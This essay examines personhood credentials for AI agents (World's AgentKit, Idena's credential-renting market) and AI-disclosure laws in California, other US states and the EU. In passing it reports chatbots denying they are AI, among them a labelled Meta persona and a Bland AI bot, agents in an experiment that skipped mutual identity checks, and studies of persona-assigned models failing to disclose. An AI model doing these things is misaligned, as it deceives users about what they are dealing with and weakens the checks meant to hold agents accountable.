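On 17 March 2026, World announced AgentKit, a set of developer tools in beta (ForkLog, 2026). It lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, which can then prove that a unique human stands behind it. World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. When an agent sends a request to a website, the site can demand a small payment, proof of a person, or both.

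Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare's x402 for Human-Verified AI Agents* reports that developers can tie many agents to one person, so that the agents share that person's limits. In an example from Blockchain News, a service offers five free requests per human, so someone who sends ten agents still gets five in total.

The credential was originally meant to show that the user was human, and an AI that presented someone's credential was cheating. With AgentKit, an AI may present it openly to show that one distinct person is answerable for what the AI does. Adler and colleagues had described this use in 2024, with an imaginary marketplace where agents post listings and haggle. An agent there could be honest about being an AI but lie about acting for a real customer.

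The new question keeps part of the status rule, since an agent with no person behind it is still excluded. The website no longer needs to know, though, whether the person or the agent clicked the button. A CAPTCHA is meant to stop AI agents, but Crowdfund Insider reports that Browserbase, which supplies them with web browsers, gives those with a World ID "verified traffic status", which gets them past anti-bot measures.

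Websites count people rather than agents because agents are hard to count and a person is a more stable unit. A developer can start a thousand identical copies of an agent, and it isn't obvious whether they are one agent or a thousand. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that an agent's uniqueness would have to come from its model, its operator and its declared capabilities.

An agent may delegate part of its task to a second agent, which delegates part of that to a third, and each should have no more authority than the one before. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the central gap in accountability is that no standard for checking such chains has been deployed. *Toward Web 4.0* also cites an experiment in which agents that were supposed to verify each other's identity occasionally agreed to skip the check.

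"Answerable" also has a limited meaning here. A website can suspend the person behind a badly behaved agent, but it doesn't know who they are. Suppose an agent with a valid credential takes $2,000 from a buyer for a bicycle that doesn't exist. The marketplace can stop that person's agents from trading there again, but the buyer can't sue the seller unless something else reveals the seller's name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that some uses will need a fuller system for identifying agents and the people they act for.

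World's October launches deal with the opposite problem, where a person needs to be present. On 18 October it announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck, were adopting its technology. A verified participant in a Zoom call gets a small blue badge. According to ForkLog, software awards the badge by comparing the participant's Orb image, a selfie taken at the time and the current video frame. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. In *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, Singal (2026) describes the banking product as combining live checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of agents.

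Nusca reports that the Zoom badge signals both that participants are human and that they are who they claim to be. The three-way match can show that the face in the call belongs to the person who enrolled, but it can't supply that person's name, which presumably has to come from an employer or another document. A bank checking whether its finance director is on the call needs the name, while a forum that wants one account per person doesn't.

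### A limit of four concert tickets

Suppose a concert organiser sells at most four tickets to each person. American law already forbids evading a seller's posted ticket limits, but the organiser still has to work out how many people are buying. Ana, who wants to go with three friends, sends one AI agent to look for seats near the stage and another to look for cheap ones. A tout who wants to resell tickets at a profit runs 500 agents, each with its own account.

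| How the seller applies the limit | Ana, two agents | The tout, 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Four per account | up to 8 | up to 2,000 |
| Four per account, with a ban on AI that works perfectly | 0 | 0 |
| Four per credential | up to 4 | up to 4 |

With credentials, both of Ana's agents produce the same nullifier. If the first buys three tickets and the second tries to buy two, the website can add up the tickets and refuse the second order because the total would be five. The same happens if Ana buys the first three herself. The tout's 500 agents also share one nullifier, so together they can buy only four tickets. A ban on AI would stop the tout's agents only if the seller could detect them, and then it would stop Ana's too.

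The limit holds only within one service. If the organiser sells through two websites, each receives a different nullifier for Ana, so each would sell her four tickets. To enforce a single limit, the two websites would have to run the count as one shared service. They could then link her purchases on both, which the credential otherwise prevents.

The tout now needs other people's credentials to buy more than four tickets. If a ticket resells for $60 above face value, each extra credential is worth $240 per concert.

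### Selling and renting credentials

Idena, a small blockchain network, shows what can happen when credentials are worth money. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman followed it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so both had reasons to present it more favorably than they did.

Idena verified people with a timed test instead of irises or passports. Every one to three weeks, at a fixed hour, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes. Since everyone took the test at once, one person could maintain two or at most three accounts. Validated accounts earned a small income in Idena's currency and could vote on how the network ran. The puzzles kept bots out during the period of the study. Idena also made accounts hard to sell by locking a fifth of each account's earnings inside it. A seller could withdraw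 that money right after the sale and destroy the account by doing so, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Instead, a rental market developed in which operators paid people to take the test and kept control of the private keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to running a pool of more than 500 participants. The median reward was $14 per session for roughly 15 minutes, while the median hourly wage was about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator could therefore pay above the local rate and still keep most of the reward. There is also photographic evidence of children taking the test for an Egyptian operator, though it isn't clear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

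The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. A month later, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards, and three of those operators controlled about 19% of the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this "puppeteering". Nearly every account had a real person behind it, but many of those people made none of the decisions about how their account was used.

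The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong. In each of the 31 largest pools, accounts acted at the same moment or one after another and sent their earnings to the operator. It is less certain that participants didn't understand what they were giving up. Some may have knowingly chosen a paid service to manage their account, though Ohlhaver and colleagues discount this, partly because they found no advertising for such services and no customer complaints. The distinction hardly matters to a ticket seller, since the operator can use the credentials either way.

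For World, the sale of credentials has been a more visible problem than renting. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites were offering World credentials obtained in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30. They warn against treating such sales as the worst case. In Idena, renting became common after the network made selling difficult, and they expect the same to happen in other schemes.

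A live face check like the one World now uses on Zoom would stop a buyer on another continent, but not a tout who pays the original holder to look into a phone when asked. Paying 499 people $30 each per concert would cost the tout about $15,000 and bring in 1,996 tickets, which resell for about $120,000 above face value. The limit still stops people who can start agents for free but can't organise a workforce, and they may be most of the people who can start agents.

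Adler and colleagues anticipated that credentials could be sold or stolen. Among their replies is that the aim is to limit the scale of deception, and a tout who has to recruit a person for every four tickets is much more constrained than one who only has to start another program. They also argue that a limited supply makes credentials expensive, because someone who sells their only credential can no longer use it. That is true of people who need their credential every day, but people who enrolled for the reward and never use it lose nothing by selling.

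A third reply is that allowing recovery discourages sales. If people can cancel a lost or stolen credential and get a new one, a seller can do the same after a sale, so buyers will pay little for a credential that may soon stop working. World planned to reissue credentials to people who returned to an Orb, but Ohlhaver and colleagues found that it had not introduced this by December 2023. Easy reissue also makes bans easier to evade. A new credential generally produces a new nullifier, so a banned tout could cancel the old one and return unrecognized. An issuer can prevent this by keeping a record that links a person's old and new credentials, but then it has to store more about them.

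Idena tried to make account rental visible. From March 2021 an account could delegate itself to a pool, and the network gave each pool one vote however many accounts it held. This limited the pools' voting power. In May 2022 independent accounts made up only 27% of the network but held about 89% of the voting power. But the network still paid rewards for each account, and delegation made pools cheaper to run. Large pools grew from 22% of accounts in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. AgentKit also makes delegation visible, but a ticket limit resembles Idena's rewards more than its votes, because a tout gains from every extra person who delegates to him, even if the delegation is visible.

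### AI output from a verified person

An AI can use a person's credential even if that person never sold or rented it. The landlady's World ID would be as valid on the email her AI assistant sent while she slept as on one she wrote herself.

This matters most where a service is meant for conversation between humans. Adler and colleagues imagine a dating app that forbids members with a "verified person" account from handing their conversations to an agent. The app cannot use the credential to detect this. It has to look for signs in members' behaviour, such as being online at all hours, which leaves it in the same position as a website that uses a CAPTCHA.

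They reply that one person with one AI-run profile does limited harm. A romance scammer is less likely to succeed with one profile than with a hundred, and if the app catches them, it can keep them from returning. This reply is persuasive for scams, which depend on volume, but it does little for a member who has spent three weeks getting to know a chatbot. For that member, the rule has failed completely, even if the app has only one such profile.

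For other purposes, it hardly matters whether a person or an AI wrote the words. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission during its public consultation on net neutrality. With personhood credentials, the commission could have limited each person to one comment. Many people might still have asked an AI to draft theirs, but each comment would have reflected one person's decision to send it.

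A credential can also protect people whom a detector would misclassify. Adler and colleagues describe a man who has lost his fluent speech and uses an AI version of his own voice on the phone. Companies that screen out synthetic voices correctly identify his voice as synthetic and block his calls. With a credential, he could show that a real person is calling while still using that voice.

### Who can enrol, and who controls the list

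About 850 million people have no official identity document, so they could not get a credential based on passports or national identity cards. Nearly everyone has an iris to scan, but people must be able to reach an Orb and be willing to look into it. Adler and colleagues name refugees as a group likely to struggle, and point out that frequent checks are harder for people who are less comfortable with technology, including many older people.

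Making the credential optional doesn't fully solve this. Adler and colleagues expect that once trustworthy owners verify their agents, everyone will grow suspicious of unverified ones, and they count this as a benefit. By the same reasoning, if most contributors to a forum carry a badge, readers may discount those without one, including people who live far from an Orb or object to having their eyes scanned. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this risk for people's speech.

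An issuer also gains power over everyone who relies on its credentials. It can refuse to enrol someone, and a hostile government can keep its critics from enrolling. A dishonest issuer could also add a thousand keys to its list that belong to nobody and use them to vote or buy tickets. Zero-knowledge proofs make this hard to notice, because a website can't see which key a visitor is using. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits and open technical designs. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says that "everything is open source and auditable". Published designs help, but Adler and colleagues observe that they don't fully settle whether a particular device has hidden functions.

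Their main protection is competition between issuers. If people can choose among several, no single issuer can shut someone out of the internet. But having several issuers also loosens the limit per person. A ticket seller that accepts three issuers may sell 12 tickets to a person who has enrolled with all of them. Adler and colleagues accept this because three identities per person are far less useful for deception than a hundred.

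Regulators have so far been the more immediate check on World. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting personal data in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw their consent. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises there, calling the collection unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for scans because payment could distort their consent. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have lifted their restrictions on the project.

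The Brazilian order is the most relevant to what happened in Idena, because payment attracts people who have no other use for a credential and so lose the least by selling it or renting it out. Without payment, however, World has to persuade people that the credential itself is worth having, which will be difficult until more websites accept it.

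## California's 2019 bot law and the state chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

Disclosure laws rely on operators to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which the operators already know. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Twelve states, including California, passed broader chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026.

### What SB 1001 forbids

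Under the 2019 law, the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), a prosecutor must prove, among other things, that the account is a "bot". The law defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the posts and other actions "are not the result of a person", but it sets no percentage. An account with 950 automated posts and 50 handwritten ones probably qualifies, while one with 600 automated and 400 handwritten probably doesn't.

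The law's definition of "person" causes a second difficulty because it includes companies. Under a literal reading, everything a retailer's chatbot posts is the result of a person, the retailer. A court would almost certainly reject that reading because the law would then forbid very little. A 2025 bill to amend the law used "human being" instead of "person".

The account must also appear on a public-facing website or app. This requirement excludes ordinary automated phone calls and probably excludes the landlady's email assistant.

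The operator must also intend to mislead someone about the account's artificial identity, and must do so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. A shoe shop's bot that calls itself Megan and accurately describes a pair of boots misleads customers about what it is but not about the boots, so the shop may well be within the law unless a court treats the name as part of the content. If the bot claims to have worn the boots for two winters, it also deceives customers about the content.

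Finally, the law applies only when the aim is to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. A bot that poses as a patient in an online support group is not covered unless it is selling something or campaigning. The law would also not cover bots like those that flooded the 2017 net neutrality consultation, because a regulator's consultation is not an election. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

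The ban applies to sites of any size, so it covers a bot on a small gardening forum in the same way as one on Facebook. The law defines an "online platform" as a website or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States, but that term matters only for an exemption that spares platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, from any duty.

SB 1001 names no penalty. In *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected California's Attorney General to enforce SB 1001 through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 1001 gives deceived customers no right to sue, though the firm thought they might try to get their money back under the Unfair Competition Law. The firm also warned that the intent requirement would make violations harder to prove.

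### One invented story, three kinds of account

A supplement company wants people to believe that its pills cured an invented customer's arthritis. It could have a program write versions of the story and post them from hundreds of accounts without human review. It could have an employee read AI drafts and press a button to post each one. Or it could run a troll farm, paying a hundred people to write the posts by hand under false names.

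| Who produces the posts | Is the account a "bot"? | Does SB 1001 forbid it? | Does false advertising law forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program, unsupervised | Yes | Yes, if a prosecutor can prove intent | Yes |
| An employee approving AI drafts | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| A hundred paid writers | No | No | Yes |

The law was written for unsupervised programs. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example of a bot. If an employee approves each draft, even after looking at it for only two seconds, it is hard to argue that the post isn't the result of a person. A company can therefore probably avoid the law by paying one employee to approve the same posts. The law also doesn't cover a troll farm where people write all the posts.

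Readers see the same lie in all three cases, and California's older law against misleading advertising covers that lie whoever writes it. SB 1001 applies only to deception about both content and identity, so it is hard to think of a commercial case that it forbids and the older law allows.

The bot law adds more in elections, where there is no equally general ban on lying to voters, partly because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects a good deal of false political speech. A campaign that was breaking the law by using bots could therefore comply by paying a hundred people to post the same messages.

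### Enforcement and anonymous speakers

There is no sign that anyone has enforced SB 1001. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) analyse a bill to strengthen the law, and neither mentions a case under it, though a case would have been an obvious thing to cite. There may still have been a quiet settlement or a warning letter. The absence of cases could mean that operators comply, that nobody can find those who don't, or that intent is too hard to prove. I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these explanations.

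The text of the law hasn't changed either. A 2026 edition of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17941* (2018) lists only the original act as its source.

The Attorney General finds out about an undisclosed bot only if someone recognises it or an insider reveals it. An investigator must then identify who runs the account. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo objected that this step may unmask anonymous people who are not running bots.

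A nurse who criticises her hospital from an anonymous account might be accused of being a bot because she posts at odd hours and repeats herself. The easiest way for her to prove she is human is to reveal who she is, and an investigator who doubts her will ask the platform for her details. She then loses her anonymity under a rule that never applied to her. American courts strongly protect anonymous speech, so this is a constitutional problem as well as a practical one.

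The objection is strongest against an early version of the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), that version required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, to respond quickly, and to send the Attorney General regular reports. Anyone who disliked the nurse's posts could have reported her as a bot. The enacted law doesn't include these requirements, and it applies only to deception aimed at a sale or an election, so her posts give investigators no reason to look into her.

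That reply works well for the nurse, but it is weaker for someone who campaigns anonymously in the week before an election, since those posts do aim to influence votes. A personhood credential wouldn't settle the matter, because the definition of a bot depends on who wrote the posts, not on who holds the account.

### The attempt to cover every bot

Assembly Bill 410 would have extended the 2019 law beyond sales and elections. Under the version that reached the Senate, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself as a bot in its first message, answered truthfully when asked about its identity, and did not try to mislead people about it. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it, but the California Legislature's status record for *AB 410* (2025) shows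 that it stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

Much of the drafting concerned posting that involves both AI and people. The bill as introduced covered accounts whose posts "are the result of generative artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone checked them. Its author then agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight. The Assembly committee compared this exemption with a 2024 law under which a clinic does not have to label an AI-written message to a patient if a licensed provider has read or reviewed it.

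The exemption makes sense for a clinic, where the provider is professionally responsible for the advice. A marketing firm could try to use it by paying one person to approve 5,000 messages in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than six seconds for each. A prosecutor deciding whether that counts as oversight would need to know how carefully the employee read the messages, which even the firm may not know.

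Human involvement matters for free speech too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring all bots to disclose themselves, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. The Assembly committee called this debatable. It cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the decisions, because the output is less connected to what a person wanted to express. If that is right, a disclosure rule is easiest to defend when it applies to fully autonomous bots and hardest when it applies to a person who carefully shapes what an AI writes. The committee also quoted Eugene Volokh and other legal scholars, who expect "murky line-drawing" between the two.

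Oakland Privacy, which opposed the bill, wanted the law to stay focused on harmful deception. It gave the example of a bot that deceives nobody, a Twitter account one of its members had built that posted whenever a surveillance item appeared on a local council's public agenda. The committee's amendments partly met this concern by limiting the bill to bots that a reasonable person could believe were human.

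### Twelve state chatbot laws

The laws of 2025 and 2026 regulate companies that offer chatbots to the public. This largely avoids Lamo and Calo's problem, because an operator with a product and paying customers is rarely anonymous. The disclosure duties also don't depend on an intent to deceive. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compared eleven enacted laws and a twelfth, Hawaii's, that was awaiting the governor's signature. He signed it, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), on 14 July, and it took effect that day. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve laws by 1 September, of which three were in force.

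The table uses Eichen and Leong's comparison, with Hawaii's date taken from the act itself.

| State | When adults must receive a notice | In force from | Penalty | Can users sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Always | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled | 1 January 2026 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | Yes |
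| Hawaii | If a reasonable person would be misled | 14 July 2026 | $500 to $10,000 per violation | No |
| Colorado | Always | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation, counting each output | No |
| Connecticut | If a reasonable person would be misled | 1 January 2027 | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation | No |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would be misled | 1 January 2027 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | Yes |
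| Rhode Island | Always | 1 January 2027 | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
| Washington | Always | 1 January 2027 | Up to $7,500 per violation | Yes |
| Georgia | Always | 1 July 2027 | $10,000 per knowing violation | No |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | If a reasonable person would be misled | 1 July 2027 | Capped at $500,000 per operator | No |

The sections on AI companions in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) start on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* instead gives October 2026 as the starting date for the state's chatbot rules, which is when other parts of the act took effect.

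In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

The count of twelve leaves out some laws on ordinary commercial chatbots. Since September 2025, Maine has required a notice when a reasonable consumer could think they are dealing with a person. Utah requires disclosure in most consumer transactions only when the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, so a chatbot convincing enough to raise no suspicion may never have to be disclosed. For higher-risk conversations in regulated occupations, such as those involving health or legal advice, Utah requires the notice whether or not anyone asks.

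### When a reasonable person would be misled

In seven of the twelve states, including California under the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an operator must give adults a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Such a rule applies to more chatbots as they become more humanlike, without the legislature having to amend it, whereas a CAPTCHA gets weaker as machines improve. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, GPT-4.5 with a persona passed for human about three times as often as ELIZA. A company whose chatbot performed like ELIZA could plausibly argue that no reasonable person would be fooled, but a company using a current model would find that much harder to argue. No state sets a percentage of people who must be fooled, and a court would look at the actual product rather than a laboratory test.

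Whether users are misled also depends on what they already know. A woman who installs an app advertised as an AI companion, and chooses the character's name and hair colour, is unlikely to be misled however human it sounds. If the same model writes to her on a dating site as "Daniel, 34", she probably will be. The operator controls how the chatbot is presented, so it is in a good position to judge whether users are likely to be misled.

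The rule could also weaken over time. If people come to assume that any stranger online may be an AI, an operator can argue that a reasonable person no longer takes a fluent reply as a sign of a human. If a court agreed, operators would owe fewer notices when people were least able to tell an AI from a human. A court could avoid this by asking whether users would know they were talking to an AI, rather than whether they might suspect it. But California's test is whether a person would be "misled to believe" they are talking to a human, which doesn't clearly require that approach.

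The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, so nobody has to decide what a reasonable person would have believed. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that this goes further than California's rule. Many people receive a notice they don't need. The European Union's disclosure duty, by contrast, has an exception for obvious cases.

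Washington's law still depends on humanlikeness in another way, because it covers only "AI companion chatbots". California, Connecticut and Washington all define these chatbots partly by their "adaptive, human-like responses" and their ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. California's definition requires the system to be able to meet a user's social needs as well, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). A chatbot that becomes more humanlike and remembers earlier conversations can therefore come under these laws even if its operator never meant to sell companionship.

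Eichen and Leong think this definition will probably cover many general-purpose chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects continuing uncertainty about which products California's law covers. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that ordinary companies could fall under Washington's law when they use chatbots to build brand loyalty. Washington exempts customer service bots, but not those that sustain a relationship and are likely to provoke an emotional response in the user. A bank's assistant that only reports a balance is exempt, but one that remembers a customer's divorce and asks how she is coping may not be.

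Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island use a narrower definition. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators can check a product for these features fairly easily, and can avoid the law by removing one, such as the unprompted questions. Although the features describe conduct, the laws are still status rules. A company that pays people to write to lonely subscribers as "Daniel" can do all three things, and none of the twelve laws requires it to tell subscribers who is writing.

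### Chatbots that claim to be human

A chatbot can contradict a notice at the top of the screen saying that it is an AI. The Senate committee's 2025 analysis quotes WIRED magazine's tests from the previous year. Meta had placed a label on its celebrity-based characters stating that AI generated their messages. When WIRED asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and continued to deny it. In other tests, testers easily got a customer service bot from Bland AI to claim to be human, while OpenAI's voice bot consistently denied being human.

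From January, operators in Washington and Connecticut must take reasonable measures to prevent a covered chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, or otherwise contradicting the disclosure. Tobey and colleagues single out Washington for protecting every user this way, but Connecticut's act does so too. Connecticut's act is unusual because its notice requirement depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, while its rule against claiming to be human applies regardless. Hawaii's similar rule covers adults only when they are seeking or receiving crisis support for self-harm or suicide.

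An operator knows that it runs an AI, but that isn't enough to comply with these rules, because the operator can't predict everything the AI will write, especially when a user has asked it to play a character. Eichen and Leong read the rules as applying even in roleplay. Under that reading, if a user asks for a detective story and then asks the detective whether he is human, the AI would have to break the fiction to answer.

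Models assigned a human persona vary widely in how often they disclose that they are AI. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Alex Diep gave 16 downloadable models professional personas, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, and asked about the source of their expertise. Over 19,200 trials, the share of answers that disclosed being an AI ranged from 2.8% to 73.6% between models. Size was a poor predictor of disclosure, as one model with 14 billion parameters disclosed in 61.4% of trials and one with 70 billion in only 4.1%. In another experiment, explicit permission to disclose raised the rate from 23.7% to 65.8%.

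Diep's questions were less direct than "Are you human?", and an answer that avoids the subject is not necessarily a claim to be human. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the chatbots in use when the Washington and Connecticut rules start. But the effect of permission suggests that many failures come from following the persona's instructions, which an operator can change. One added instruction is probably not enough, though, since about a third of the answers still contained no disclosure.

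Whether a failure breaks the law will depend on what courts accept as "reasonable measures". The Assembly committee thought an opening notice would be simple to program and noted that preventing later denials requires testing with many hostile prompts, which software can now generate. Tobey and colleagues describe rules proposed by Colorado's Attorney General in August 2026 that would take into account how well an operator tests, monitors and corrects its chatbot. Those rules concern harmful outputs to minors, but courts elsewhere could borrow the approach. An operator that kept records of such tests could then defend itself even if its chatbot occasionally denied being an AI, and a deceived user might have no claim.

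### What people do when they know

*Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 paper by Xueming Luo and three other marketing researchers, tested how disclosure affects sales by randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to receive scripted sales calls from chatbots or people. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

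*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, reports a second experiment from that year. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Each participant played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Participants' bias against bots persisted even as the bot kept cooperating.

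People in both experiments acted on the information, which is a reason to give it to them and also a reason an operator might hide it. If disclosure cuts a company's sales by four-fifths, a $2,500 penalty that nobody seems to have imposed is unlikely to make the company disclose. These results are from 2019, though, and people who now use chatbots every day may react less strongly. Luo's team found a smaller effect among customers with previous experience of AI.

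More recent experiments on persuasion found that labeling messages as AI-written had almost no effect. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

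The same seems to hold in conversation. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. They told some participants that the model was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The model used facts to argue for a true conclusion, though, and a label might matter more when people rely on trust in the speaker.

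This is discouraging for a law about elections, because a clearly labelled bot's arguments may persuade voters as much as arguments they think a neighbour wrote. Disclosure still gives voters accurate information, and it may affect things these experiments didn't measure, such as whether people confide in a chatbot or fall in love with it. But users of companion apps usually know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder every three hours gives most of them no new information.

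Legislatures seem to have recognised this for children. Ten of the twelve laws go beyond notices and restrict how a chatbot may behave with minors. Washington's, for instance, requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from simulating loneliness when a child wants to leave, encouraging the child to keep secrets from parents, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. An operator can check a transcript for each of these without asking whether the child was fooled. A person who did the same things to a child through a chat app would do similar harm, but Washington's chatbot law wouldn't apply to them.

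## The European Union's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required the "provider" of any AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers AI companions, customer service bots, phone agents and talking robots. Like the newer state laws in America, it doesn't depend on an intent to deceive. *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article in its current form.

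A provider is a company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a hotel rents a booking chatbot from a software firm, the duty falls on the software firm as the provider. If the hotel commissions its own chatbot and runs it under its own name, the hotel is the provider. The provider doesn't need to detect whether the system is an AI, but it designs the system before knowing who will use the chatbot or how closely hotel staff will supervise it. Both can affect whether guests must be told they are dealing with an AI.

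The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines on applying the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but under its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in every language. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, so they presumably apply now.

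### What counts as telling someone

People must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the system. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the conversation will usually be enough. A chatbot can start by writing that it is an AI, and a voice assistant can say so aloud. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that services on the website use AI.

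For AI companions, children's products and advice on money or health, the Commission expects periodic reminders as well, though it warns of "banner blindness", people's tendency to ignore notices they see too often. A provider must also design the system to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. This requirement creates the same difficulty as the rules in Washington and Connecticut against claiming to be human.

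The police can use undisclosed AI if a law authorises it for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Commission gives the example of an undercover AI agent. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still disclose that it is an AI.

### When the answer is obvious

Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious, given the context, to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard is related to the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. Under the guidelines, a provider first identifies who is likely to encounter the system, including people it was not aimed at. The provider then considers how much an average member of this group would notice, and it must be able to demonstrate its conclusion.

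A realistic voice, a human writing style or a profile picture of a person makes the exception harder for a provider to use. The European Commission notes that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from humans, and limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left about the nature of the interaction", without giving a percentage. In the listening experiment by Li and colleagues, people judged even the least convincing voice system to be human 7% of the time, and it isn't clear that this counts as "almost no doubt".

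Two of the Commission's examples fall within the exception. One is a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a person. The other is a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, provided that its nature is obvious to all players. A help-desk chatbot is outside the exception if customers may take its replies for a person's. A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a live animal is also outside it. Nobody would mistake the pet for a human, but the duty is about whether people realise that they are dealing with an AI.

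The EU does not require disclosure when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. The Commission does not accept that public awareness of AI is enough to meet this exception, because people may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. The exception therefore covers fewer cases as AI becomes more humanlike. Growing awareness could, however, weaken California's rule, which requires disclosure only when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they are dealing with a human.

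The guidelines arguably go further than the law by denying the exception to providers of systems open to a public that includes children, elderly people or others to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 mentions only a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so a provider could argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission has substituted someone easier to mislead. The Commission could reply that, under the Act's recitals, providers should consider vulnerable groups.

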